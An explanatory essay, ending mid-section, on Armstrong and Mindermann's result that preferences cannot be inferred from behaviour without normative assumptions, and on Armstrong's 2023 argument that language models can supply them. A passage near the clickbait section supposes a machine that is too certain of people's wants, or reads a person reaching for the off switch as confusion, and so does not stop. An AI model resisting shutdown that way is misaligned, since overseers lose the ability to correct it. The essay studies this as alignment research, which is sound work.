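# Stuart Armstrong's argument that language models can supply the assumptions needed to infer human preferences

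## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants

In a short 2023 forum post, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that large language models can help machines work out what people want. These models learn from enormous amounts of human text, and in Armstrong's view they have absorbed from it descriptions of the assumptions people make when they infer one another's motives. The post answers a problem Armstrong had helped to pose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proved that a person's wants cannot be inferred from their behaviour without such assumptions.

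### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function, a rule that scores what a program does, and the program learns by trial and error to score highly. The rule is often hard to write. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a boat-racing game in which the program never finished the course because it scored higher by crashing round in circles. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and infers the reward function that the person seems to be following. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the method in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted both to model how humans and animals learn and to give artificial agents goals. A program could instead copy the person's actions, but it would then do no better than the person and might fail in a new setting.

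The usual formal goal, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) repeats, is to find a reward function for which the observed behaviour is optimal. Many reward functions pass that test, even one that gives zero to everything, since every action then earns the same reward. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward does not change the order of preference. Some of it goes away if the observer can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann study an ambiguity that remains because people do not act optimally.

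Researchers commonly allow for human error by assuming noisy rationality, on which a person picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Better actions are then more likely, but worse ones remain possible, so an occasional mistake does little harm to the inference. But human error is often systematic. In one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a judgement towards it, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Noisy rationality can't account for such errors because it assumes that people value more whatever they do more often. Researchers who rely on it would therefore infer a preference from a mistake that someone makes nine times out of ten.

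Researchers have built models of particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and these can do better when the person has the bias being modelled, but someone still has to choose the model. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes the field as assuming either approximately optimal behaviour or a planner with bounded rationality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if the person's behaviour does not come from the assumed decision model, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own.

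### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The obvious next step is to infer the wants and the errors together. Armstrong and Mindermann set this up as follows. The world consists of states, and in each state a person can take various actions. A policy, written π, is a full description of what the person does: one action for every state. A reward function, R, gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and it represents what the person wants. The planner, p, is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. It holds all of the person's skill and foresight, and all of the forgetfulness, bias and plain blundering too. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy when

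p(R) = π,

and the planner-reward pair (p, R) is then a decomposition of that policy.

The observer sees the policy π and has to find both the planner p and the reward R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π perfectly, for every situation the person could meet, so watching more behaviour would add nothing. Asking the person about their goals would not help either, because the answer is part of the policy, and whether it is sincere, confused or the reverse of the truth depends on the planner.

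Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Observing behaviour alone therefore does not restrict R. They regard this as a case of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

Armstrong's forum version of the argument illustrates the theorem with a toy agent. The agent is programmed only to press button 0 until an outside observer presses button X, then switch to button 1, and switch back if the observer presses X again. The same program fits three different accounts of what the agent wants. It may want to press button 0, and X is a kind of coercive brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, and X frees it from an annoying obligation. Or it may be fully rational throughout,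 and X changes which button it enjoys.

A helper that guesses someone's reward function wrongly can serve them badly. Regret measures how much worse a policy does, by a given reward function, than the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a lower bound on worst-case regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, in which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied an agent that sees its own rewards through a faulty channel. Their proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R, and the same reasoning applies here. A policy that earns a total of v under R earns −v under −R. Let M be the best total that any policy can reach under R, m the worst, and v the total of the helper's policy. The helper's regret is M − v if R is the true reward function, and v − m if −R is. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. If we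 choose the R for which M − m is largest, it follows that, whatever the helper does, some reward function it cannot rule out gives it at least half of the greatest regret possible.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the bound with a household robot that gets a maximal reward reading whenever it stands in the shower. That reading may come from a short circuit. But if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reward reading for cakes may be the false one, and the robot has no way to choose between the two without further information. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a later, related theorem with the same factor of one half.

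### Why simple explanations do not help

Both sets of researchers admit that these results are not very surprising. Such results, called "no free lunch" theorems, arise when one makes no assumptions, and the standard remedy is a simplicity prior, a rule that favours explanations with shorter descriptions. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists choose among them by preferring the simple ones. One would expect the same rule to favour a natural explanation of behaviour over a contrived one, such as the planner that ignores its input.

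It does not lose out. As their measure of simplicity Armstrong and Mindermann take Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They then construct three degenerate pairs, which reproduce the behaviour exactly but which no person would accept as an account of what the agent wants:

- The indifferent planner with the zero reward function. The planner returns π regardless, and the person wants nothing.
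- The greedy planner with the reward function R_π. Here R_π gives 1 to whatever action the person takes in each state and 0 to every other action, and the greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The person wants exactly what they do and never errs.
- The anti-greedy planner with −R_π. This planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and −R_π gives its lowest value to whatever the person does. The person gets everything wrong, always.

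According to *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, a forum post about the result, the simplest accounts of human behaviour include ones in which people are always fully rational, always fully anti-rational, or have no preferences.

These pairs are short because each needs little code beyond the policy itself. Given any compatible pair, including the one that people would endorse, a very short program can obtain π by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn π into the indifferent planner and pair it with a zero reward. A few different lines turn π into R_π, which checks whether an action is the one π prescribes, and pair it with the greedy planner, which needs only a loop to find a maximum. Adding two minus signs then gives the anti-greedy pair. The extra code has at most some constant length c, however complicated the person may be, so no compatible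 pair can be shorter than the degenerate pairs by more than c.

The reversed pair (−p, −R) also fits the same behaviour. The planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. If (p, R) is a faithful account of a person, then under (−p, −R) the person wants the exact opposite and consistently fails to get it. The two descriptions differ in length by about two minus signs. A simplicity prior might still slightly favour one, but which one depends on arbitrary details of the programming language.

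A double negation can hide in any theory, including one in physics. Occam's razor still works in physics because the doubly negated theory makes the same predictions, and predictions are what the physicist wants. A helper, however, takes the reward function out of the pair and maximises it, so if the sign is wrong, it will work against what the person wants.

Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count running time. These should penalise the greedy pair, which has to run π once for every available action to find the best one. But a planner can avoid this by reading the reward function's source code, detecting π inside it and running π once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function always allows a degenerate pair, because each such pair has either a trivial planner or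 a trivial reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but allows hybrids that use the indifferent pair's trick in some states and the greedy pair's trick in the rest.

### Two chess positions

Suppose a chess player meets an easy position and a hard one, once each, and both offer a good move and a bad move. The player finds the good move in the easy position and plays the bad move in the hard one. The player wants to play well, so the true reward function gives 1 for a good move and 0 for a bad one. A helper infers a reward function from the two moves, then plays both positions itself to maximise the inferred reward. The last column shows the regret under the true reward function, by which perfect play is worth 2.

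| Planner | Reward function | Helper plays (easy, hard) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best move when the position is easy, the worst when it is hard | True: good 1, bad 0 | good, good | 0 |
| Greedy | R_π: 1 for each move the player made, 0 for the others | good, bad | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | −R_π | bad, good | 1 |
| Takes the worst move when the position is easy, the best when it is hard | Reversed: good −1, bad 0 | bad, bad | 2 |
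| Indifferent | Zero | anything | up to 2 |

All five pairs yield exactly the moves the player made, and would still do so if the player repeated the same play in both positions a thousand more times. The moves therefore don't support any one pair over the others, even though nearly everyone watching would conclude that the player was trying to play well and found the second position too difficult.

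A helper that maximises R_π copies the player, including the blunder, so it is no help. Yet copying is the cautious choice if the only candidates are the true reward function and its reverse. Its regret is 1 under either, whereas playing two good moves has a regret of 0 under the true function and 2, the worst possible, under its reverse.

### Proof and conjecture

The length of a description depends on the language used, and one can always invent a language in which the favoured pair is a single symbol and every other pair takes a very long description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which describing the wrapping and negating operations adds at most c to the length, for some c that seems intuitively low. They prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within c of the shortest compatible pair (Proposition 7) and the reversed pair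 is within c of the original (Proposition 8). They conjecture, but do not prove, that the pair people would endorse is longer than the degenerate ones (Conjecture 9). A proof would be hard to give without a formal definition of the endorsed pair, and such a definition would probably already solve the whole problem.

The conjecture could be false even if both propositions hold. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy computes it from that person's real planner and real reward function. The endorsed pair could then be slightly shorter than any degenerate pair, and applying Occam's razor strictly might find it.

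Armstrong and Mindermann give several arguments against this possibility, some stronger than others. The first is that human biases are very detailed. For example, anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and an adequate pair has to specify how strong it is in each case and for each person. Such a pair also lets one compute the person's regret in every state, a calculation that is trivial for the degenerate pairs. This shows that the endorsed pair is long, but the argument requires it to be longer than the human policy, which is also long.

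Their argument from contingency is that judgements of rationality vary with who is judging and how they are asked. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which answer is rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. Even the order of the questions affects how people assess their own values. If judgements of rationality vary like this, a decomposition contains information about the person judging that isn't in the policy of the person being judged. This is a better argument, though still a qualitative one. Lastly, they point out that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, which they call indicative, not a proof. Even "indicative" may be too strong, since people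 can overlook a short program for a very long time.

### Objections from reviewers and readers

In the reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) for NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, one referee found little new in the no-free-lunch theorem because Everitt and colleagues had already proved it with a corrupted reward channel in place of the planner. The reply to the reviews did not change the referee's mind. The referee considered the simplicity argument the real contribution but wanted firmer support for it. The draft had a theorem where the published paper has Conjecture 9, and that theorem relied on the assumption that the facts about a person's biases are complex even for someone who knows the policy. The reply persuaded the referee about that assumption.

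One referee also complained that being "among the simplest" programs means little if the constant c is large, because the number of programs within c bits of the shortest grows exponentially with c. The published paper gives no upper limit for c, but in an ordinary programming language the wrapper is a few lines of code, far shorter than any description of a human being. Another referee objected that existing methods perform well enough without recovering the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this for many well-specified problems, but they are concerned with systems that must do better than the people they learn from.

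Readers on the forums where Armstrong posted the argument raised a more practical objection. They suggested that we could rule out the absurd explanations by assuming that human values are fairly simple and that people are fairly competent at pursuing them. A reply under *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* was that we would then infer the wrong values, because simplicity favours the conclusion that people have no preferences at all, and a crude notion of competence treats biases as preferences. The chess example supports this reply. The player got one move out of two right under both the true reward function and the reversed one, so assuming competence cannot distinguish them. The greedy planner with R_π fits that assumption perfectly, since it implies that the player never blundered. The true and reversed reward functions are also about equally simple, so no trade-off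 between competence and simplicity picks out the true one in this case. The objector partly agreed, and claimed only that the result would be wrong in a less meaningless way.

A commenter on Armstrong's post tried to rule out wrong reward functions with concrete cases. If someone picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich when they could have stabbed themselves, this one observation seems enough to discard the reversed reward function, but only if we already assume that the sandwich is the better outcome for them. Armstrong replied that ruling out any particular reward function takes at most one bit of information, but that a great many others are simpler than the right one, and adding enough examples to remove them all amounts to writing in the right one by hand. His reply relies on Conjecture 9. The commenter countered that a single test discards many harmful reward functions at once,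 and the two never agreed on how many tests would be enough.

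## What a normative assumption is, and whether the need for one matters

People regularly infer what others want, and they often reach the same conclusion. In *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice*, Armstrong points out how often we agree that someone is angry, or that drink has impaired someone's judgement. But the impossibility theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions. A normative assumption is an assumption about the reward function, the planner or both that nobody can deduce from behaviour and that favours some decompositions of a policy over others. It is, in effect, a view of what people are likely to want, or of what counts as roughly rational.

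The inference from agreement to shared assumptions seems sound. If behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, two observers who settle on the same one either made similar assumptions or got lucky, and luck can't explain how often people agree. Armstrong argued in the comments under his post that people's models of each other's values are part of the definition of human values, which do not exist independently. But people could share assumptions that are wrong, and a commenter objected that a machine that learns how we judge each other's values will also learn our misjudgements. Armstrong also worried about locking in today's judgements, and proposed giving weight to what people want their own preferences to be. The commenter still thought extracting the assumptions would be no easier than extracting the preferences. Armstrong agreed, but did not think either task was impossible.

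### Why more data does not help

A normative assumption looks like an ordinary statistical prior, the odds an observer gives to rival explanations before seeing any evidence. But an observer can correct an ordinary prior with more data. Suppose someone is 99 to 1 confident that a coin is fair and not weighted to land heads nine times in ten. Ten heads in a row should change those odds to between 3 and 4 to 1 in favour of the weighted coin. By Bayes' rule,

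odds after = odds before × P(data | explanation 1) / P(data | explanation 2).

Two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of those probabilities is always 1. If an observer starts out thinking the true pair is a thousand times more likely than its reverse, or the other way around, no observation will change those odds.

Choosing between theories that make the same predictions matters for preferences, though it hardly matters in physics. A comment under the forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. They might prefer not to drink coffee, and drink it only because they can't wake up without it. Or they might be making a mistake by avoiding heroin, since they would act as if they wanted it once they had tried it. Given a suitable account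 of human error, both explanations predict the same behaviour, but a helper acting on the first would cut down the person's coffee, while a helper acting on the second would supply them with heroin.

Armstrong and Mindermann express the need for an assumption in a formula. The probability that a person with reward function R follows policy π is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners p, and P(p) is how likely the observer thinks each planner is beforehand. Without P(p) the left-hand side has no value, so behaviour can't count for or against any R.

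Their comparison with Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is loose. As Charles Pigden explains it in Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought*, Hume's idea is that moral conclusions do not follow from premises that contain no moral words. The claim that someone wants money is about their mind and is not a moral claim. An "ought" comes in only when a machine treats the reward function as what it should maximise. Still, the logic is similar, since premises that mention only behaviour do not entail a conclusion about wants.

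*Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that a simple normative assumption can single out a complicated reward function. Armstrong has also suggested that, for a machine that understands human concepts, it might be enough to point to a collection of psychology research and say that it is roughly true. Some normative assumptions are easy to overlook, such as the assumption that a single number can represent what a person wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that this neglects the possibility that some human values cannot be measured on a common scale.

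### Alice's call

Armstrong's standard example, which he credits to Xavier O'Rourke, is a hand of poker. Alice is playing Bob and must call or fold, which ends the hand. She has a full house, kings over tens. Of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold, only the two remaining tens would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

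| | Thinks she has the better hand | Thinks Bob has the better hand |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | Call | Fold |
| Wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

Alice's call rules out two of the four combinations of desire and belief, but we still can't tell what she wants or what she believes. Her belief about Bob's cards is part of the planner, so this is a small example of the impossibility result.

*Poker example: (not) deducing someone's preferences* gives reasons why more observation might not settle the matter. If Alice wants Bob, she may have played hard for money earlier so that he would enjoy his final victory more, and people have strong motives to lie about both attraction and poker strategy. Armstrong later conceded that in practice we could probably tell, for instance from what Alice confesses to her closest friends or what she does if she glimpses Bob's cards. If she saw the two tens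 and called anyway, we would conclude that she wants to lose, but only because we assume that she knows four tens beat a full house and acts on that knowledge. An agent that wanted to win but always misused what it saw would also call. Armstrong argues that such an agent is possible but does not fit our model of a human being.

We could also try to infer what Alice wants from how she reaches her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch two short programs she might be following. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, which suggests she wants the money. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half, which suggests she wants Bob. The theorem does not rule out this inference, because it covers only what an observer can learn from the policy, and different programs can produce the same action.

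However, the inference depends on the names of the variables, and a human brain has no variable names. The "chance of winning" in the second program is a number computed from how Bob behaves. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* raises the possibility that Alice thinks Bob is a skilled bluffer. His confidence would then be a sign of a poor hand, and Alice would be trying to win when she seemed to be losing on purpose. Connecting an internal symbol to the thing in the world it stands for is the problem of symbol grounding. If the number moved in the right direction whenever Bob revealed his cards, or rose when Alice's own cards were better, it would be more plausible to read it as her chance of winning.

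Solving symbol grounding does not remove the need for a normative assumption. Armstrong acknowledges that his method assumes the preferences in a person's mental models correspond to their actual preferences. A commenter added that people also model their friends' preferences, so an observer still has to decide which of the modeled preferences are the person's own.

### Russell's objection

Stuart Russell, who helped to introduce inverse reinforcement learning, doubts that the result matters much. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Human Compatible* (2019), he agreed that people are not perfectly rational but denied that it is fundamentally impossible to recover their preferences from their behaviour. His example of imperfect rationality was Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo. Anyone who assumed that Lee was perfectly rational would have to infer from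 his losing moves that he wanted to lose, when in fact he couldn't calculate the winning ones. Russell would have machines use what psychologists know about human limitations to interpret such moves.

He then considered the chess champion Garry Kasparov. It is logically possible, Russell said, that Kasparov wanted to lose every game but was so irrational that he kept playing the best moves he could. His delight at winning and anger at losing would also have to be reversed. This is the reversed pair (−p, −R) described earlier. Russell linked it to "radical interpretation", the philosopher Donald Davidson's term, and objected that such explanations take away the meaning of the word "preference". He asked in what sense a player would want to win if he resigned every time he could give checkmate in one move. Similarly, it would be daft to say that someone who picks a $1,000 bill over a lump of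 coal really prefers the coal. Russell proposed instead to assume "minimal rationality", meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. An observer can start from such choices and gradually infer the rest.

Davidson would have rejected the reversed Kasparov. Kirk Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* describes radical interpretation as interpreting someone without assuming that they share one's language, culture or psychology. Davidson held that an interpreter must find the person largely rational to regard them as an agent at all. Even experiments in which students fail simple logic tests depend on this, because the experimenter must take the students to be responding sensibly to the task in order to identify the failure. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*,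 Davidson accepted that even with this requirement there will always be rival interpretations, and that no objective criterion decides among them.

Minimal rationality is itself a normative assumption, because it restricts the planner and no amount of behaviour could establish it. The reversed Kasparov behaves exactly like the real one. Russell may be right that minimal rationality is part of what "preference" means. In that case we get it from our understanding of the word, not from observation, and a machine with only a record of people's choices would lack it. Russell did not think that he and Armstrong radically disagreed, and called the difference perhaps "a matter of emphasis". The possibility of reversed explanations did not worry him, because people infer each other's preferences reasonably well by assuming a minimum of rationality. Armstrong often describes the problem as "impossible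 in theory, but doable in practice".

### Beyond obvious choices

How much the result matters therefore depends partly on how much minimal rationality can rule out. In the earlier chess example, a player found the good move in an easy position and blundered in a hard one. Minimal rationality excludes the reversed reward function, because a player who wanted bad moves would have played one when the choice was easy. It excludes the anti-greedy pair for the same reason. This is progress, because neither simplicity nor a general assumption of competence could distinguish the true reward function from its reverse.

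Assuming that the player doesn't miss obvious choices still leaves two degenerate pairs. In one, the player wants nothing, so there is no obvious choice to miss. In the other, the player wants exactly what they do, so they never miss one. To exclude the second pair, the observer must also assume that the player wants the same thing in both positions. Russell's plan of working from obvious choices to harder ones also needs this assumption.

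Someone also has to decide which choices are obvious. Ludwig discusses an imagined people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard. He doubts that they are possible, because anyone who has a concept must be able to draw the simplest inferences involving it. If he is right, some choices should be obvious to everyone who understands them. Whether many others are obvious depends on the circumstances. Russell noted that people act within a hierarchy of commitments, so it would be silly to wonder why he was not trading stocks on his phone during the interview. He also accepted that there may be real cases where it is unclear what is driving someone's behaviour.

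The rule is least reliable when people make mistakes in choices that require no difficult calculation. Russell's own list of human failings includes short-sightedness, weakness of will and loss of temper. Someone who intends to stop after one drink and takes a second has made an easy choice, but that choice may not show what they want overall.

### Clickbait

In a 2019 forum post, Armstrong based his case for the result's practical importance on an example of this kind. He defined clickbait roughly as something a person is likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. Clicking takes no calculation, so a machine that relied on minimal rationality alone would count every click as evidence that the person wanted the article.

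Suppose a social media company wants less clickbait in its feeds. Its programmers collect some examples, measure how users engage with them, and train a neural network to find other posts with similar engagement. They label the clear cases among these, retrain the network, audit the results and perhaps try to isolate the features that matter most. Armstrong thinks this could work, but the programmers have to recognise clickbait when they see it at every stage. Labelling photographs of dogs also takes judgement, but that judgement approximates a fairly objective definition of a dog. The definition of clickbait refers to what the user wants, so the programmers can apply it only by making normative assumptions.

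The programmers' assumptions usually do little harm, because they resemble those of the users. Armstrong wants programmers to notice that they are making these assumptions, even when they think they are only fixing bugs, so that they can look out for cases in which users would judge differently. He also expects the network to behave badly on new kinds of material, because "human preferences" is a product of makeshift evolutionary solutions rather than a single natural category. The programmers would have to patch each failure with further assumptions.

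The company is imaginary, and Armstrong offers no measurements of how often such failures happen. Some of the trouble he predicts would affect any vague category, not just ones involving preferences. Clickbait raises a further difficulty. If the company asked users afterwards whether they were glad they clicked, it would be making the sensible but normative assumption that their later answers reveal more about what they want than their clicks do.

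The assumptions matter more when a machine can overrule the person. Russell's remedy for mistaken goals is a machine that is uncertain about what people want, and therefore asks permission and lets them switch it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that a machine has less incentive to defer to a person if it is too certain about what they want and considers them irrational. Even an uncertain machine needs some normative assumption to conclude that a person reaching for the off switch wants it off. If it attributed the gesture to confusion, it would have no reason to stop.

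## The 2023 argument and the objections to it

A machine that needs normative assumptions has to get them from somewhere. In 2019 Armstrong expected people to write them in. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes a plan in which the machine does most of the work of inferring preferences, but its designers supply the correct assumptions and definitions. In an undated comment about morally loaded words, Armstrong hoped that a machine could learn such subtleties "from observations or from human published papers", so that nobody would have to enter them all by hand. His post *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong on 2 January 2023, argues that language models have in effect already done this. The argument runs as follows:

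1. Nobody can deduce the goals of a possibly irrational agent from its behaviour without normative assumptions.
2. Human writing describes those assumptions, sometimes openly and sometimes by implication.
3. Large language models have absorbed these descriptions from the text they trained on.
4. A user can elicit the assumptions by asking a model about a particular case.
5. A model can therefore get from a description of what someone did to a description of what they wanted.

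The post is short, and a comment of 10 February 2023 links back to it. It attracted modest attention, with 12 comments and 29 points from readers' votes. Another technical post from the same day reached 119 points.

### Playing to lose

Armstrong starts from Russell's example of Kasparov. He agrees that it would be ridiculous to suppose that a world champion, playing the computer Deep Blue in public for $700,000, was trying to lose. But Armstrong has tried to lose at chess to his own young daughter, without making it obvious, to give her some confidence. Sometimes he couldn't get her to see the trick available to her, so he wanted to lose, played badly and won anyway, which is what Russell thought it absurd to say of Kasparov. Armstrong is fairly sure that Kasparov would also hold back in a private game against a daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars.

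We use context to decide which explanation to believe. Armstrong restates the 2018 result as a claim that a machine will not learn what context means without added assumptions. For example, real dollars and Monopoly dollars are both coloured paper, and he denies that the higher value of real dollars is an objective fact about the universe.

This weakens Russell's position less than it might seem to. People lock up real money and leave play money in a box with the dice, so an observer who assumes, as Russell does, that people generally make the obvious choice could learn which kind they value. The father is a harder case because he is hiding his aim. Anyone who saw only that game would take him for a weak player who wanted to win, but someone who had also seen him beat adults would suspect otherwise. Given Russell's assumption, then, observing enough of a person's life may reveal much of the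 context. Some such assumption is still needed to infer anything about what the person wants, and Armstrong proposes a way to supply it.

### Asking GPT-3

Armstrong tried the idea on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In his first prompt, Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for the prize and moved a queen to d3 when d4 would have been better. Armstrong asked for a best guess at whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did, citing his fame as a grandmaster, his passion for chess, the money and the prestige. In the second prompt, Kasparov made the same move against his young daughter, "who he was trying to encourage to play chess". GPT-3 answered that it was difficult to say, but that he probably cared more about encouraging her to play and enjoy chess than about winning.

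Both answers are sensible, but the second prompt states the father's aim, so GPT-3 only had to repeat it. In Armstrong's own games, nobody stated the aim, and the difficulty was working it out. Neither answer mentions the queen move. GPT-3 might have said the same if Kasparov had played the best move on the board, which would mean it was guessing his goal from the setting and ignoring what he did. Armstrong could have checked this by changing the move and deleting the words about encouragement.

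A further example is more informative because the prompt did not give the aim away, and the answer depended on the act described. Armstrong wrote that he had grown red in the face and shouted insults at some people, and asked whether he wanted to help them. GPT-3's answer was that it did not sound like it, because shouting insults is usually a sign of anger or frustration. He then asked whether he might want to help in any context. The reply was that he might have been trying to help if the people had done something wrong and he meant to make them aware of it, but not if they had done nothing wrong and he was simply angry. This leaves out people who shout insults to help someone blameless, as some sports coaches do.

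Armstrong says GPT-3 did reasonably well on a few other examples that would be obvious to a human, but he doesn't say how many he tried. A handful of prompts with one reported answer each can show that a model sometimes gets such questions right, but not how often, or whether it would handle cases that people find difficult. Armstrong claims only that GPT-3 has some judgement, and predicts that its successors will have more.

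A larger test from the same month fits that prediction. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) tested how well models understand fiduciary obligations, the legal duties of someone such as a trustee who must act in another person's interests. On thousands of labels constructed from US court opinions, OpenAI's then-latest model was right 78% of the time and its previous release 73%. A model from the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 scored 27%, worse than random guessing. These results support Armstrong only indirectly, because knowing what a trustee owes someone is different from knowing what that person wants.

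### Text is behaviour too

Writing is behaviour, so everything a person would write is part of their policy, just as their chess moves are. A language model's training text is therefore a vast record of human behaviour and nothing else, so it is puzzling how the model could have learned what observation can't supply. Armstrong had written earlier that nobody can deduce human theory of mind, our ability to work out what others think and want, merely by observing humans, and that a machine would need at least some labelled examples to learn human preferences.

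The puzzle goes away once we separate what people say about goals from whether they are right. To predict text well, a model has to learn that when a world champion plays for $700,000, people usually write that he wanted to win. We can establish by observation that people write this, but predicting text never tests the model on whether the champion did want to win. If every writer had always been wrong about motives in the same way, the model would have had the same training data and made the same predictions. Armstrong's wording allows for this, since he says that models have absorbed "(descriptions of)" human normative assumptions.

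The designer still has to decide that the assumptions the model describes are correct, and does so by building a system that takes the model's answer as its estimate of what a person wants. This is itself a normative assumption, roughly that people's ordinary judgements of each other's goals are right, and no amount of text could establish it. Armstrong does not deny this, and his post says that the 2018 result remains true. The designer's one short assumption brings in many details about prize money, daughters and insults that someone would otherwise have to write down, but it also brings in people's shared mistakes.

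In an earlier exchange in *All of Stuart_Armstrong's Comments + Replies*, Armstrong argued that even a very capable helper could not help a sufficiently alien creature without an alien theory of mind, because it would only be projecting human assumptions onto the alien's behaviour and statements. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the helper should start by learning the alien's theory of mind, and found it surprising that a very intelligent helper might be unable to do so. Humans are alien to a machine in the same way, and human text is a collection of their statements. If statements were not enough for the helper to understand the alien, it is unclear why they would be enough for a machine to understand humans.

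One difference is that people read the model's answers and supply part of the interpretation themselves. When GPT-3 writes that Kasparov wants to win, we already know what "wants" means. A model trained on alien writing could predict the next alien word in an account of an alien chess game, but we would not know whether that word meant "wants" or "fears". A machine that acted on the answer without a human reader would need some other way to connect the word to its meaning.

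One commenter doubted that human writing describes the assumptions well enough. SoerenMind, in *All of SoerenMind's Comments + Replies*, calls the 2018 work "our paper" and so is presumably Armstrong's co-author, Sören Mindermann. SoerenMind argues that writing in which someone infers a goal from an action is rare, and often inaccurate or incomplete because goals are hard to put into words. SoerenMind therefore suggested using the model to predict behaviour from goals instead. "Rare" seems too strong, since novels, biographies and court opinions often explain people's motives. But Armstrong had already made the related point that people write for other people, who take much for granted, so there are few explicit labels for a machine to use.

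### Evolution as a substitute

Another commenter thought that a machine might not need normative assumptions, because it could use facts that don't come from behaviour instead. Natural selection produced humans in a particular environment, so their rewards should correlate with inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how well they spread their genes, including through relatives), and their imperfect decision-making should be efficient in that environment.

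Armstrong and Mindermann answered in 2018 that human goals are not evolution's goals. A couple who use contraception, for example, are not trying and failing to have as many descendants as possible. But the commenter claimed only that human goals correlate with evolution's, which this answer does not rule out.

A more serious problem is that natural selection acts on what organisms do. Someone who wants to eat and does so will leave as many children as someone who wants to starve but is so irrational that they eat exactly the same meals. Selection therefore can't favour one over the other unless the second kind of mind needs more resources to run. Evolution can explain why people eat, but to conclude that they want to, we have to assume that their wants, and not only their actions, are aligned with fitness.

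### Whose feedback?

A commenter who repeated Armstrong's prompts got the same results from text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3, but not from the original model, davinci, which gave a huge range of creative but unhelpful answers. The commenter attributed the difference to human feedback, which OpenAI had used to train the later model. As far as the commenter could tell, OpenAI had not published the details of this training. The company had made particular choices to create a user-friendly product, and could have collected feedback from different groups of people or given them different specifications.

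Davinci may have absorbed the same assumptions from text but failed to treat the prompt as a question that needed a straight answer. In that case, feedback would have made the assumptions easier to elicit without changing them much. Alternatively, feedback may have changed the model's answers about people's motives, and some of the assumptions Armstrong elicited would then come from the people who gave the feedback or the company that instructed them. A few prompts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Sampling many answers from davinci would help show whether the sensible ones outnumber their opposites.

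The choice of people matters because people disagree. Sorensen (2025) observes in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that most alignment work treats preferences as uniform, although they vary between and within individuals, groups and societies. Americans and Indians explain behaviour differently, so a model trained on text from both will have learned more than one set of normative assumptions. Its later training influences which set its answers reflect.

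Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles for the annotators who give feedback, and says that developers rarely make clear which one they intend. Suppose an annotator approves the answer that Kasparov wants to win. If annotators extend the designers' judgements, the approval shows what OpenAI would think about Kasparov. If they provide evidence, the approval is one person's testimony about how people read motives. If they have authority, the approval carries weight because an annotator gave it. Armstrong's argument needs something like the evidence role, since he wants the assumptions that people in general make. Feedback collected to make a product pleasant to use may be poor evidence of those assumptions.

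According to IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, developers train models on preferences generated by language models as well as on human ones. An odd assumption in one model could then pass to the next without anyone choosing it.

### From words to the world

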